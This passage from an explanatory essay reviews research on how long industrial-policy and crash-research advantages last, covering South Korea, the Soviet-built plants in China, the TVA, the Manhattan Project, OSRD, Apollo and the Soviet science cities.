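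Lane finds that investment did not fall in the non-targeted industries, which could still borrow from commercial banks and from Japan, but it rose much faster in the targeted ones. This rules out the strongest version of the objection, though investment elsewhere could still have grown less than it would have without the drive. Cheaper materials biased the comparison the other way, because they raised growth in the non-targeted industries that bought them and made the drive look less effective. When Lane adjusts for these links, the estimated main effect is larger but less precise.

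In an earlier study, which Lane cites, Yoo argued that the drive may have hurt South Korea's exports compared with those of similar countries. Lane does not settle that question, because he does not measure the drive's cost or its effect on the whole economy. Choi and Levchenko's estimate of a 3 to 4 per cent welfare gain is meant to account for both, including the customers that subsidised firms took from their competitors. However, the estimate comes from a model in which most of the gain is due to learning by doing.

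### The cases that get studied

Researchers study South Korea partly because it became rich. A study of one successful country can show that its policy helped, but not how often similar policies help elsewhere. Juhász and colleagues conclude in their review that recent research, on the whole, gives a more positive picture of industrial policy than older work did. They credit the newer studies with better methods, but these methods do not correct for which programmes get studied. Researchers need detailed records and clear start and end dates, which programmes that achieved little may lack.

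Failures are easy to find outside this research. The Cato Institute points to Mao's China, where the government had villagers smelt steel in backyard furnaces. It also discusses work by Cherif and Hasanov, two International Monetary Fund economists who favour industrial policy but think its design matters. They argue that South Korea and its neighbours did better than countries such as Malaysia because their governments made firms compete in export markets and held supported firms to account.

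Lane also thinks success probably depends on capable officials and suitable political incentives. The threat from North Korea gave Park's government a strong reason to want steel and machinery that worked, and the government did not choose the industries because of lobbying. A government under less pressure might spend the same money much less effectively. The Korean results show that temporary support can have effects lasting decades, but we can't use them to estimate how likely another programme is to succeed.

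### Distance from the frontier

Like most research on industrial policy, these studies give little evidence about a country's lead over others. Even Lane's export measure, which does compare South Korea with other countries, can show an advantage when the country's share of the market is small. His index equals South Korea's share of world exports of a product divided by its share of all world exports. If the country sells 1 per cent of the world's exports overall, it needs only slightly more than 1 per cent of steel exports to have a comparative advantage in steel, and an index of 2 would mean a share of just 2 per cent.

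Both countries were also catching up with foreign technology. South Korea's planners wanted its heavy industry to match that of the advanced countries, and French spinners were adopting machinery that Britain already used. Catching up may well be easier to subsidise than leading, because a follower can see what works and sometimes buy the equipment. None of these studies measures how long a sponsor stayed first in the world or shows a sponsor holding a frontier technology alone.

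## When does the advantage fade or reverse?

In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build 149 large industrial plants, many of them mines, power stations and heavy factories. In *Industrial clusters in the long run*, Heblich, Seror and colleagues (2026) estimate that output per person in the host counties was 80 per cent higher in 1982 than it would have been without the plants, but 20 per cent lower by 2010. The host counties still became richer between those years because China grew so quickly, but similar counties overtook them.

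Nine of the plants closed, all of them mines, but most of the others adapted to the market economy and remained leaders in their industries. They now account for only about 2 per cent of value added in their counties, so the decline must have come from the businesses around them.

### Using airbases to estimate the effect

China's planners put these "Million-Rouble Plants" where they expected them to succeed. They looked for good transport and nearby coal and ore, and they preferred farming provinces with little industry. Heblich and colleagues match each of 98 host counties with a county similar in these respects that got no plant. Matching can't account for unrecorded reasons for choosing a site, so they also use the planners' fear of air raids.

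Generals helped choose the sites, and they wanted the plants out of reach of US bombers flying from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. North-eastern China was relatively safe because Soviet and North Korean fighters based nearby could intercept the bombers. After the Sino-Soviet alliance collapsed in 1960, Soviet bases became a threat and the safe area shrank to the interior. A county's safety in 1953 therefore influenced whether it got a plant, but was much less relevant to later military decisions.

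Heblich and colleagues measure a county's safety by how hard it was for enemy aircraft to reach, counting nearby allied bases as an added difficulty. Among the matched counties, one standard deviation more safety raised the chance of getting a plant by about 37 percentage points. This effect can be used to estimate how much a plant raised output. Suppose that safety raises the chance of a plant by 40 percentage points and later output by 20 per cent on average. If safety affects output only through the plants, a plant must raise output by about 50 per cent, because the whole average gain comes from the 40 in every 100 counties that got a plant as a result of being safe.

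The weakness in this comparison is that many exposed counties were closer to the south-eastern coast, which boomed once China opened to trade, so the apparent harm from the plants could be due to poor location. Heblich and colleagues control for the cost of travel to major ports and for each county's safety in 1964. They also find the same pattern when they leave out the coastal provinces or the south. These checks weaken the objection, but they can't rule out every advantage of being in the regions that boomed.

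The fading is better established than the reversal. When Heblich and colleagues compare the matched counties using the same controls but not the airbase method, host counties are about 34 per cent ahead in 1982 and 10 per cent ahead in 2010, and the 2010 gap is too small to distinguish from zero. Only the airbase method puts host counties behind in 2010, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from about 1 to 32 per cent behind. The estimates have also changed between versions. In 2019 Heblich and colleagues reported that the advantage had "fully eroded", and in a later working paper they estimated that host counties were twice as productive in 1982 and 30 per cent less productive in 2010.

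### What happened to the businesses nearby

Between 1998 and 2007, other manufacturers in the host counties were about 23 per cent less productive than similar manufacturers elsewhere. They also applied for fewer patents and were more likely to charge unusually high markups. The decline of old industries or state-owned firms doesn't explain these differences, which remain when Heblich and colleagues compare firms of the same age and ownership type that make the same products.

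Part of the explanation is that firms organised themselves around the big plant. Its suppliers, its customers and other firms in its industry produced almost 10 per cent of output in the host counties, while equivalent firms produced about 6 per cent in the matched counties. Suppliers and customers innovated less, and Heblich and colleagues think this is because these firms could live off their connection to a successful plant. But this can't be the whole explanation, because firms with no such connection also did badly, and they produced most of the output.

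Would-be founders also seem to have left. In a 2015 survey, about 1.1 per cent of working-age graduates in host counties ran a company or were second in command, compared with 1.7 per cent in the matched counties. Graduates from host counties were also more likely to have moved to another province, especially if they were managers. Heblich and colleagues argue that an economy specialised around one plant offered founders little to build on. The survey can't show whether these departures came before or after the decline began, because ambitious people also leave places that are already declining and make the decline worse by leaving.

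### Steel plants that received training

*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) studies the same Soviet programme, but follows individual steel plants rather than counties, and finds gains that grew for 40 years. Each of the programme's 304 steel plants was supposed to receive modern Soviet machinery and about three years of training from Soviet experts. Deliveries ran late, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped sending equipment. By then 98 plants had received both the machinery and the training, 91 only the machinery, and 115 neither.

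Accidents partly determined which plants benefited from Soviet technology. Plants in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each waiting for a copy of the same Soviet blast furnace. Baotou and Tangshan received theirs, but a fire destroyed Taiyuan's. Instructors trained the workers at Baotou but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. A researcher who visited in the early 1960s found that Baotou made high-quality steel, while Tangshan's workers copied Soviet products without understanding them and scrapped a great deal of steel. Taiyuan was still using old equipment.

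After seven years, plants that received only machinery produced 12 per cent more steel than plants that received nothing, but after 20 years the difference was not significant. Training added another 19 per cent to output within 20 years and 49 per cent after 40. The three groups had similar output, staff and equipment beforehand, and Giorcelli and Li find no sign that the government later favoured the trained plants with more inputs or loans. This is unusually good evidence that skills made the gains last, but no group received training alone, so it does not show what training would have achieved without modern machinery.

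These results are compatible with the decline of the host counties, since a plant can do well while its county declines. The findings on suppliers and customers are harder to reconcile. Giorcelli and Li find that firms linked to a trained plant did better than firms linked to a plant that had received only machinery. Heblich and colleagues find that firms linked to the big plants did worse than similar firms in counties with no plant. Both findings can be true because the comparison groups differ. For example, if firms in counties without a plant score 100 for productivity, those linked to trained plants might score 85 and those linked to untrained plants 70. However, Heblich and colleagues also find that counties declined by similar amounts however complete their plants were when Soviet help ended, so training seems to have helped the plants more than the surrounding areas.

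By 2022 six of the world's ten largest steel producers were Chinese, and five of those six belonged to clusters that had received Soviet training. But China's huge demand for steel would probably have produced some giant steelmakers anyway, and the largest producers do not necessarily have the most advanced technology.

### The Tennessee Valley

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is a US government corporation that Congress created in 1933 to modernise a poor farming region. It built roads, a 650-mile navigation canal, and dams that supplied cheap electricity. At its peak in the early 1950s, the federal subsidy was worth about 10 per cent of the average household's income. In 1959 Congress required the power system to pay for itself, and the subsidy soon became negligible.

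*Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compares the TVA region with similar counties in the areas of six proposed authorities modelled on the TVA, which Congress considered but never approved because of political infighting. Between 1930 and 1960, the TVA region gained both farming and manufacturing jobs relative to those counties. By 2000 it had lost all of the extra farming jobs, but its manufacturing employment was still growing faster than theirs, 40 years after the subsidies had ended.

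Kline and Moretti attribute the difference to agglomeration, which helps factories much more than farms. The dams and roads also remained useful after the federal subsidies stopped, which is enough to explain some of the lasting effect.

The Tennessee Valley's gains from agglomeration did not make the whole country richer. When factories move there, local firms benefit from having more neighbours, but firms in the places they leave have fewer. Kline and Moretti find that productivity responds to density in much the same way everywhere, so these gains and losses cancel out. They still estimate that the programme was worth its cost, with benefits of $23.8 billion and costs of $17.3 billion. All of the net benefit came from the infrastructure's direct effect, which raised national manufacturing productivity by about 0.3 per cent.

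### Do the positive studies stop too early?

Two other programmes with good results began during the Second World War. Garin and Rothbaum's *The long-run impacts of public industrial investment on local development and economic mobility* (2025) studies the plants that the US government built outside the main industrial centres. Men born before the war in counties that got a plant earned about 2.5 per cent more as adults than men from similar counties, and the gain was larger for those from poorer families. Mitrunen's *War reparations, structural change, and intergenerational mobility* (2025) studies Finland, which had to send the Soviet Union ships, machinery and other industrial goods from 1944 to 1952, and whose government supported the industries that made them. Workers in the places most affected moved out of farming and were still earning more about 20 years later, and their children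 got more education.

Heblich and colleagues suggest that such studies may report more positive results partly because they end sooner. Mitrunen's main results are for around 1970, when the Finnish programme was about as old as the Chinese programme was in 1982. At that point the Chinese counties were still far ahead. Garin and Rothbaum's tax records mostly cover 1969 to 1984, and their census data suggest that places with wartime plants had partly returned to normal by 1990.

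| Programme | What the study follows | Last main observation | Years since support ended | Effect by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-aided plants in China | Host counties | 2010 | 28 | Behind similar counties |
| Soviet training in China | Steel plants | About 2000 | 40 | Still growing |
| Tennessee Valley Authority | Counties | 2000 | 40 | Farming gains gone, manufacturing gains still growing |
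| US wartime plants | Counties | 1990 | 45 | Partly faded |
| Finnish war reparations | People and municipalities | About 1970 | 18 | Still present |

The table's figure for the Chinese counties starts from 1982, because central planners kept directing workers and capital to them until about then. Counted from the Soviet withdrawal in 1960, the figure would be 50 years.

The length of the studies can't fully explain the different results. The Tennessee Valley's advantage in manufacturing was still growing 67 years after the programme began, while the Chinese counties lost theirs in under 60. The contrast is even greater if we count from the end of support. Places that got a wartime plant still had more manufacturing employment in the twenty-first century, so they don't fit a general pattern of reversal either. Later data from Finland could show either a lasting advantage or a reversal.

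The American plants' distance from the industrial centres may also have mattered. Heblich and colleagues note that a later Chinese programme in remote areas also had good long-term results. In a lecture on recent research, Réka Juhász reported little evidence of local spillovers from programmes of this kind. If that is right, the American plants may have attracted other factories without making them more productive.

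### Two programmes that missed the computing frontier

Steelmaking and power generation were established technologies when governments paid for these plants. Japan's Fifth Generation project and France's Plan Calcul aimed at the frontier of computing, where it was much less clear what to build.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. This needed a lot of computing power, so the researchers designed special machines in which hundreds of processors shared the work. The government spent about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) over ten years.

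By 1992 the researchers had built working machines with up to 512 processors and a programming language for them. The machines could not converse or reason as the ministry had hoped, and there was little commercial demand for them. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that special hardware for logic programming was hard to justify, and AI research was moving in other directions. The ministry offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners.

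The project did give young researchers on loan from companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC experience of parallel computing, which they took back to their employers. But Japan gained no lead in AI. The project's announcement had also alarmed other governments, and the United States, Britain and the European Community started or expanded their own computing programmes partly in response.

France launched Plan Calcul in 1966 to avoid depending on American computers. General Electric had taken control of Machines Bull, the leading French computer maker, in 1964, and the US government had held up exports of powerful computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. The French government arranged the merger of several smaller computer businesses into a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII). It supported CII with several hundred million francs in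 its first five years and pressed public bodies to buy its machines.

CII was part of a plan to escape American control, but its first large computer was an American design made under licence. It later developed its own machines but remained far smaller than IBM and dependent on public customers. In 1973 it joined Siemens and Philips in a European computer venture, Unidata. Two years later the French government abandoned Unidata and chose to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, the American-controlled successor to Machines Bull.

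The research institute that the government set up under the plan long outlasted the company's independence. Now called Inria, it is still one of Europe's main centres of computer science. In the 1970s its engineers built an experimental network, Cyclades, which made the computers at each end responsible for checking that data had arrived, an idea the internet's designers adopted. France had paid for the research, but companies everywhere could use it, and American ones gained most commercially.

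Neither programme has a comparison group, so nobody can say how Japanese or French computing would have developed without it. It is much easier to show that both missed their main goals, because the goals were public and the results were visible.

### What lasting effects seem to require

The best-supported condition for a lasting advantage is that people learn enough to replace what the government bought. By the late 1960s the Soviet steel machinery was out of date. Plants that had received training as well as machinery developed a newer steelmaking process and adopted modern casting equipment, while plants that had received only machinery were no more likely to do so than those that had received nothing. The trained plants also opened their own technical schools, so their skills did not disappear when the first generation retired. The evidence comes mainly from one industry in a planned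 economy, where the state kept every plant open. In a market economy, the weaker plants might have closed, or rivals might have hired away the trained engineers.

Skills are not enough to preserve an advantage if the technology goes in another direction. The Japanese researchers were highly trained, but much of their work was on machines that few people ended up using. The Chinese engineers could apply what they knew to the next way of making steel because customers still wanted steel. This comparison rests on case histories, and one could easily find others in which a failed project's staff later did something important.

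Effects on a region may also last longer if many kinds of business can use what the state builds. A bakery and an aluminium smelter can both use a road or cheap electricity, whereas a specialised plant mainly helps firms that can supply it or use its products. The Tennessee Valley and the Chinese counties fit this explanation, but they also differ in their institutions, industries and surrounding economic growth. The evidence from within China is a little more direct. Plants near the start of the production chain, such as those making basic materials, did somewhat more harm to local innovation and productivity than plants nearer the end. Firms that used technology similar to the big plant's seem to have avoided this harm, although the estimates for them are imprecise.

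Whether firms face competition before the support ends may also matter. The Chinese host counties kept their advantage while planners decided where people worked and what factories received, and lost it after workers and investment could go elsewhere. The South Korean firms that kept growing had been selling abroad from early on. But China's reforms affected the whole country and came when the plants were already more than 20 years old. We can't tell how much of the decline the reforms caused and how much would have happened anyway as the counties became more specialised.

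## How long have states kept the lead they won by crash research programmes?

In a crash programme, a government spends heavily to reach one technical goal as fast as it can. The steelmakers of South Korea and China were catching up with technology that other countries already had, but a crash programme usually aims to be first, so its lead can be dated. Three American programmes and one Soviet one mostly produced short leads, but their laboratories, skills and research towns often lasted for decades.

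### The atomic bomb

Between 1942 and 1945 the US government spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. Only about 4 per cent of the money went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the weapons. More than four-fifths went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where the government built factories to make the explosive material. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium can explode in a bomb, so workers had to separate it from almost identical atoms or turn other uranium into plutonium inside a reactor. A rival that had every American drawing would still have needed years to build the plants.

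The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949, so the lead lasted four years and six weeks. As late as July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Britain followed in October 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States only limited control over events. In mid-1947 it had only about 13 bombs. The Soviet Union kept installing communist governments in eastern Europe, and it blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The bomb may have made Stalin more cautious, but nobody can test that. The American lead in number of weapons lasted much longer than the monopoly. The United States had about 170 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first, and it kept the larger stockpile until the late 1970s.

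The lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter, though its length depends on the milestone. These weapons use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen atoms, which can release hundreds of times more energy. The United States tested a full-scale device on 1 November 1952, but with its refrigeration equipment it weighed about 80 tons, too heavy for any aircraft to carry. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device that a bomber could carry, but it got most of its energy from ordinary fission and its designers could not have made it much more powerful. On 22 November 1955 they tested a two-stage bomb comparable to the American design. The American lead was therefore nine months if measured to the 1953 test, or three years if measured to the 1955 test. The Soviet Union led by about six months in dropping a two-stage bomb from an aircraft, which it did in the 1955 test and the United States first did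 with a comparable weapon in May 1956.

Building the atomic bomb first did not give the United States a longer lead with the hydrogen bomb. By 1952 the Soviet Union had its own reactors, weapons designers and fusion research to build on. Most historians think Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues worked out the two-stage design largely by themselves. The spy Klaus Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but the main one did not work.

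### What ended the monopoly

The basic science behind the atomic bomb was never secret. Chemists in Berlin published the discovery of fission in January 1939, and laboratories in several countries repeated the experiment within weeks. American and British physicists later stopped publishing on the subject, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading names had disappeared from the journals and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the Smyth Report, a general account of the project that showed which methods had succeeded. The Soviet government soon had a Russian translation. The bombings had also shown everyone that a bomb was possible, which had been the largest uncertainty.

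Espionage helped the Soviet Union test its first atomic bomb only four years after the United States. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. Soviet designers also had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which would have made the American lead six or seven years.

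The stolen designs alone do not explain the timing of the Soviet test, because the Soviet Union also had to make the plutonium. Its first production reactor started only in June 1948 and had yielded enough for a bomb by about the middle of 1949. Better designs could not have brought the test forward much unless the plutonium had also been ready earlier. Espionage also helped with the reactors, so its effect is hard to separate from that of Soviet industry.

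American officials had also hoped that a shortage of uranium would slow the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, worked with Britain to buy up the world's best ore and believed that the Soviet Union had very little. In 1945 Soviet search teams found more than 100 tons of uranium compounds in occupied Germany, which Soviet scientists later said had saved them about a year. Mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, some of which used forced labour, supplied more.

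None of this would have mattered without a rival government determined to catch up. The Soviet Union had begun a small project during the war, and two weeks after Hiroshima Stalin turned it into a crash programme with almost unlimited resources, which produced a bomb in four years. Britain decided to build its own in January 1947 and took nearly six. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a good deal about the bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nuclear technology a US government monopoly, ended most co-operation. Britain also had far less money and urgency than the Soviet programme. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these factors counted, but the rival's effort seems to have mattered at least as much as its access to secrets.

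### The small number of nuclear states

Eighty-one years after the first test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. This small number might look like a lasting result of the Manhattan Project.

The timing of later nuclear programmes suggests that the original secrets were not the main barrier to building a bomb. Six countries had the bomb by the end of 1967, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having it. After the United States, a new country had acquired it about every four years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. In the 56 years since, only India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built the bomb, or one country every 14 years, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. If the secrets had been the main barrier,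 we would expect newcomers to have appeared faster as those secrets leaked and the technology aged.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not fully explain why the spread of nuclear weapons slowed. The countries that most wanted the bomb probably built it first, so the pace might have fallen anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea signed but later announced its withdrawal. Other controls also contributed. International inspectors check that civil nuclear material does not go missing, and after India's test in 1974 the main exporting countries agreed to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. The United States also promised to defend many of its allies, and in the 1970s it put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes.

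The Manhattan Project indirectly explains part of why so few states have nuclear weapons. American promises of protection were more believable because the United States had a large arsenal. The material that made the first bomb so expensive is also still the hardest part of building one, so export controls concentrate on it. But West Germany, Japan and Sweden had the industry and the scientists to build a bomb by the 1960s or 1970s and chose not to. The ability to make nuclear weapons has spread much further than the weapons have. The project gave the United States a few years of monopoly, and the decades of restraint since then have depended mainly on alliances, treaties and inspections that governments had to keep up.

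### The laboratories that stayed

The wartime fission laboratories and project sites were the predecessors of postwar national laboratories, most of which are still operating (Gross and Sampat 2023, *America, Jump-Started*). Los Alamos opened in 1943 and still designs and maintains nuclear weapons. Oak Ridge now does research in many fields. A second weapons laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in 1952.

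Los Alamos and Oak Ridge have survived for more than 80 years, but the US government has funded them throughout, so we can't calculate their persistence, the share of an effect that remains after support ends. They show that a state can keep an institution going long after the lead that justified it has gone, but not that the institution would last without support.

### Wartime research contracts

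The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) is a better test because the government closed it in 1947. It had managed most of the wartime research on radar, rockets, radio and medicine, and the early work on fission. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

OSRD contracted most of its research out to universities and firms. The money was quite concentrated. An earlier version of the study, Gross and Sampat's *America, Jump-started* (2020), lists 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors, worth $462 million at the time. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received 23.1 per cent of the money, the California Institute of Technology 16.6 per cent and Harvard 6.3 per cent. OSRD's leadership included people from all three. The ten largest university contractors together received 61.5 per cent, and the ten largest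 firms only 12.5 per cent. These shares leave out most of the spending on the atomic bomb, because OSRD handed fission research over to the Army in 1943. The Manhattan Project cost about four times as much as all of OSRD's contracts combined.

To see what lasted, Gross and Sampat divide American patents into "clusters", each of which is one field of technology in one county. For each cluster, they calculate the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work. They then compare how patenting changed between 1930 and 1970 in clusters with larger and smaller shares. In simplified form, for each year *t* they estimate

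ln(patents in year *t*) = *β*ₜ × ln(OSRD share) + cluster effect + year effect.

The cluster effect removes permanent differences between clusters, such as Boston always having had more inventors than a farming county, and the year effect removes changes that affected the whole country. The coefficient *β*ₜ then measures how much more patenting had grown by year *t* in clusters with a larger OSRD share.

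Before 1940, growth in patenting did not differ significantly between the clusters that later received funding and those that did not. Patenting then rose sharply in the funded clusters, fell back when the contracts ended, and grew rapidly again in the 1950s. Gross and Sampat estimate that a cluster with twice the OSRD share had about 20 per cent more patenting by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. By then, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no funding.

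Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the home of MIT and Harvard, is the extreme case. The Boston area was not a centre of electronics before the war, but OSRD put its main radar laboratory at MIT. Patents in communications rose almost thirtyfold during the war, then fell back to roughly their old level. By 1965 they were more than ten times the pre-war number.

OSRD may have picked places and fields that were about to boom anyway. The similar growth before 1940 makes this less likely, as does the fact that OSRD chose projects mainly for their value in winning the war and gave little thought to civilian demand afterwards. But military needs and commercial promise could still have coincided in a field such as electronics, which accounts for most of the result.

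Continued government funding doesn't seem to explain the effect. Many of these places received defense research money during the Cold War, but the effect was about as large in clusters that received little of it. The effect also didn't come mainly from OSRD's own contractors or from patents that cited OSRD inventions. New firms started in the funded clusters, and existing firms moved research there from other places and fields. This looks like the agglomeration that kept factories in the Tennessee Valley. The effect was also about twice as large in counties with a leading university.

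OSRD widened the gap between places, because all of its long-run effect came from counties that had been in the top 5 per cent for patenting in the 1930s. Within the funded clusters, however, patenting became less concentrated, mainly because the largest patent holder's share fell. Gross and Sampat describe former company towns that came to have many different research organisations. A government can evidently concentrate a technology in one region while more organisations in that region learn to produce it.

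Some of the local gains probably came at the expense of other places. Clusters that received only a little funding did worse after the war, perhaps because research moved to the heavily funded ones. The comparison between clusters measures how far they diverged, so it can't show how much invention the country gained overall.

A comparison with other countries addresses that question more directly. After the war, patenting in the quarter of technology classes with the most OSRD funding grew over 50 per cent more in the United States than in Britain and France, relative to fields that OSRD did not fund. The difference would be 50 per cent if, for example, patents in unfunded fields doubled in all three countries, while patents in the most funded fields doubled in Britain and France but tripled in the United States.

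The 50 per cent figure is a difference in growth, so the United States did not necessarily have 50 per cent more patents than Britain or France in these fields. A country that started behind could grow 50 per cent more and still be behind. Britain and France had also suffered far more from the war, though comparing funded with unfunded fields inside each country removes the effect of damage that hit all fields equally. Patents are also weak evidence of how long a lead lasted. Several countries had radar before the war, and in 1940 Britain gave the United States the magnetron, which much of the MIT laboratory's work depended on. OSRD shifted American invention towards electronics for at least a generation, but nobody has shown that it gave the United States a lead of any particular length.

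### Apollo

On the usual definition, Apollo won the longest lead of all. Americans landed on the Moon in July 1969, and 57 years later no other country has put a person there. But the lead has lasted this long in large part because rivals lost interest. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972, and the government then dropped the project. The Soviets had already used a robot to bring back lunar soil in September 1970, only 14 months after the first American samples and at much lower cost.

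The United States remained the only country to have landed people on the Moon for half a century, but it lost the practical ability to do so again. Its last landing was in December 1972, and it stopped making the rocket that the missions used. Between 2011 and 2020, American astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russian spacecraft.

Apollo's economic effects were smaller than its reputation suggests. NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 dollars, according to a draft of the main study, Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2023). Its contractors employed 30,500 people on NASA work in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965. By 1988, NASA and its contractors together employed only 52,224.

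Kantor and Whalley had to account for the possibility that NASA hired firms that were already about to grow. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the technologies a space programme needs, and searched American patents from before 1958 for them. From this they identified which industries in which counties already had suitable skills when the space race began. They compared how these industries and others changed between 1947 and 1992.

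Kantor explains in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that employment, output and capital in the space-related industries grew by 35 to 50 per cent relative to industries and counties without space-related skills. But other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. Firms became larger without becoming much more productive. Each dollar that NASA spent raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with the 60 to 80 cents that Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, gives as typical for government spending. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) describes the economic effects as "only modest", whereas its 2023 draft had called them "meaningful".

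Kantor and Whalley find that Apollo's effects were not much larger in the late 1980s and early 1990s than in the 1960s and 1970s. If the programme had started self-reinforcing learning, its effects should have grown over time. NASA kept spending throughout, so the finding does not cleanly show what happens when support ends. The study covers only manufacturing in large urban counties, so it would miss benefits from research at universities and NASA's own centres, as well as any that went to service industries or other countries.

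Kantor argues that Apollo had few spillovers because it combined existing ideas for one purpose and added little new knowledge. That does not fully explain the contrast with OSRD, which also paid mainly for applied research. One difference may be that OSRD's work advanced radar and electronics and had many civilian uses, while there was little demand for lunar landers. The two studies also measure different outcomes, and a county can produce many more patents without its factories becoming more productive. The clusters OSRD funded may also have grown partly at the expense of others. The programmes' spillovers therefore did differ, but probably by less than the headline results suggest.

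### Soviet science cities

The Soviet Union also won several races, and its leads were even shorter. It launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched one less than four months later. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, ten months before the first American did.

Much of the Soviet work on weapons and space took place in "science cities", towns that the government built or expanded around research institutes. Soviet physicists designed their first atomic bomb in one of them, Sarov. Research funding was cut massively after the Soviet state collapsed in 1991, so the towns are an unusually severe test of what can last after a programme ends.

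Military and strategic considerations largely determined where the science cities went, according to a draft of the main study, Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia's *The long-run effects of R&D place-based policies* (2020). Schweiger and colleagues compare each science city with places that were similar when the government established it and had been developing in a similar way. The military and strategic motives make this comparison more reliable, because planners are less likely to have simply picked the places with the best economic prospects.

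Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2022) report in *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* that science cities in present-day Russia are still more innovative and productive than the places matched to them for comparison. The science cities also have more highly skilled workers and pay them better. Russia still supports some of these cities, but the researchers rule out differences in public resources as the explanation. They attribute the result to a mixture of persistence, because skilled people stayed, and agglomeration, because their presence gave others a reason to come or remain.

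The science cities did better than the Chinese counties with Soviet-built plants, which had fallen behind similar counties by 2010. A research town may adapt more easily than a steel town because scientists and engineers can apply their training to new problems. That would fit the evidence from the Chinese steel plants, where training outlasted machinery. But the Chinese counties were also competing with places in one of the fastest-growing economies in history, while the science cities only had to do better than other Russian towns during a long crisis.

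The comparison is only with other places in Russia, so the science cities could have kept a local advantage while the country declined, and we can't tell whether they kept up with laboratories in California or Germany. Even a local effect matters for judging such a policy, as the three economists explain in a column for CEPR, a network of European economists. If moving research to a chosen town has no lasting effect, the country is as likely to lose as to gain.

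### Leads and institutions compared

A lead ends when a rival catches up, which the leading government can only partly control. An institution can last as long as somebody funds it, and skills can last longer if the people who have them stay. In the table, the ages of laboratories and agencies are as of 2026.

| Programme | Lead over the next country | What outlasted the race |
|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb | 4 years | Los Alamos, 83 years old and still funded |
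| US hydrogen bomb | 9 months or 3 years, depending on the milestone | Livermore, 74 years old and still funded |
| OSRD research | Not measured | Agency closed after 6 years, but funded clusters were still pulling ahead in 1970 |
| Apollo | 57 years so far, with no landing since 1972 | NASA, 68 years old and still funded |
| Soviet space programme | 4 months for a satellite, 10 months for a person in orbit | Science cities, still ahead of similar Russian towns decades after the Soviet collapse |

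## What decides which firms or agencies end up in control?

The US government paid for both the atomic bomb and wartime radar research. Eighty years later it still owns every American nuclear weapon, while private companies in many countries own the electronics industry that the radar work helped create. One reason is that Congress passed a law reserving nuclear technology for the state and never did the same for electronics.

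### Choosing who gets credit

Much of the cheap credit in South Korea's heavy-industry drive went to chaebol, the family-controlled conglomerates that include Hyundai and Samsung. Officials wanted big projects finished quickly, and a group that had already completed a construction contract or met an export target looked safer than an unknown firm. The government relied on its own company, POSCO, for steel and did not finish privatising it until 2000.

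To measure how the largest firms grew afterwards, Choi, Levchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Superstars or Supervillains?*, added up the sales of the top three firms in each of 11 manufacturing sectors and divided the total by all manufacturing output. This share rose from 10.1 per cent in 1972 to 28.5 per cent in 2011. They count each company in a chaebol separately, so there were almost certainly fewer owners than firms behind the 28.5 per cent.

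Faster growth in sectors with large firms accounted for 57 per cent of the increase. The rest came from the top three firms gaining ground within their own sectors, and about half of that was due to new firms entering the top three. But many of the early leaders lasted. A firm in the top three had a 91 per cent chance of still being there a year later and a chance of more than 45 per cent of being there after 38 years. If every leader had faced the same 9 per cent risk of dropping out each year and none had returned, only about 3 per cent would have remained. Since the data run from 1972 to 2011, the 38-year figure describes firms that were already in the top three in 1972 or 1973, before most of the loans.

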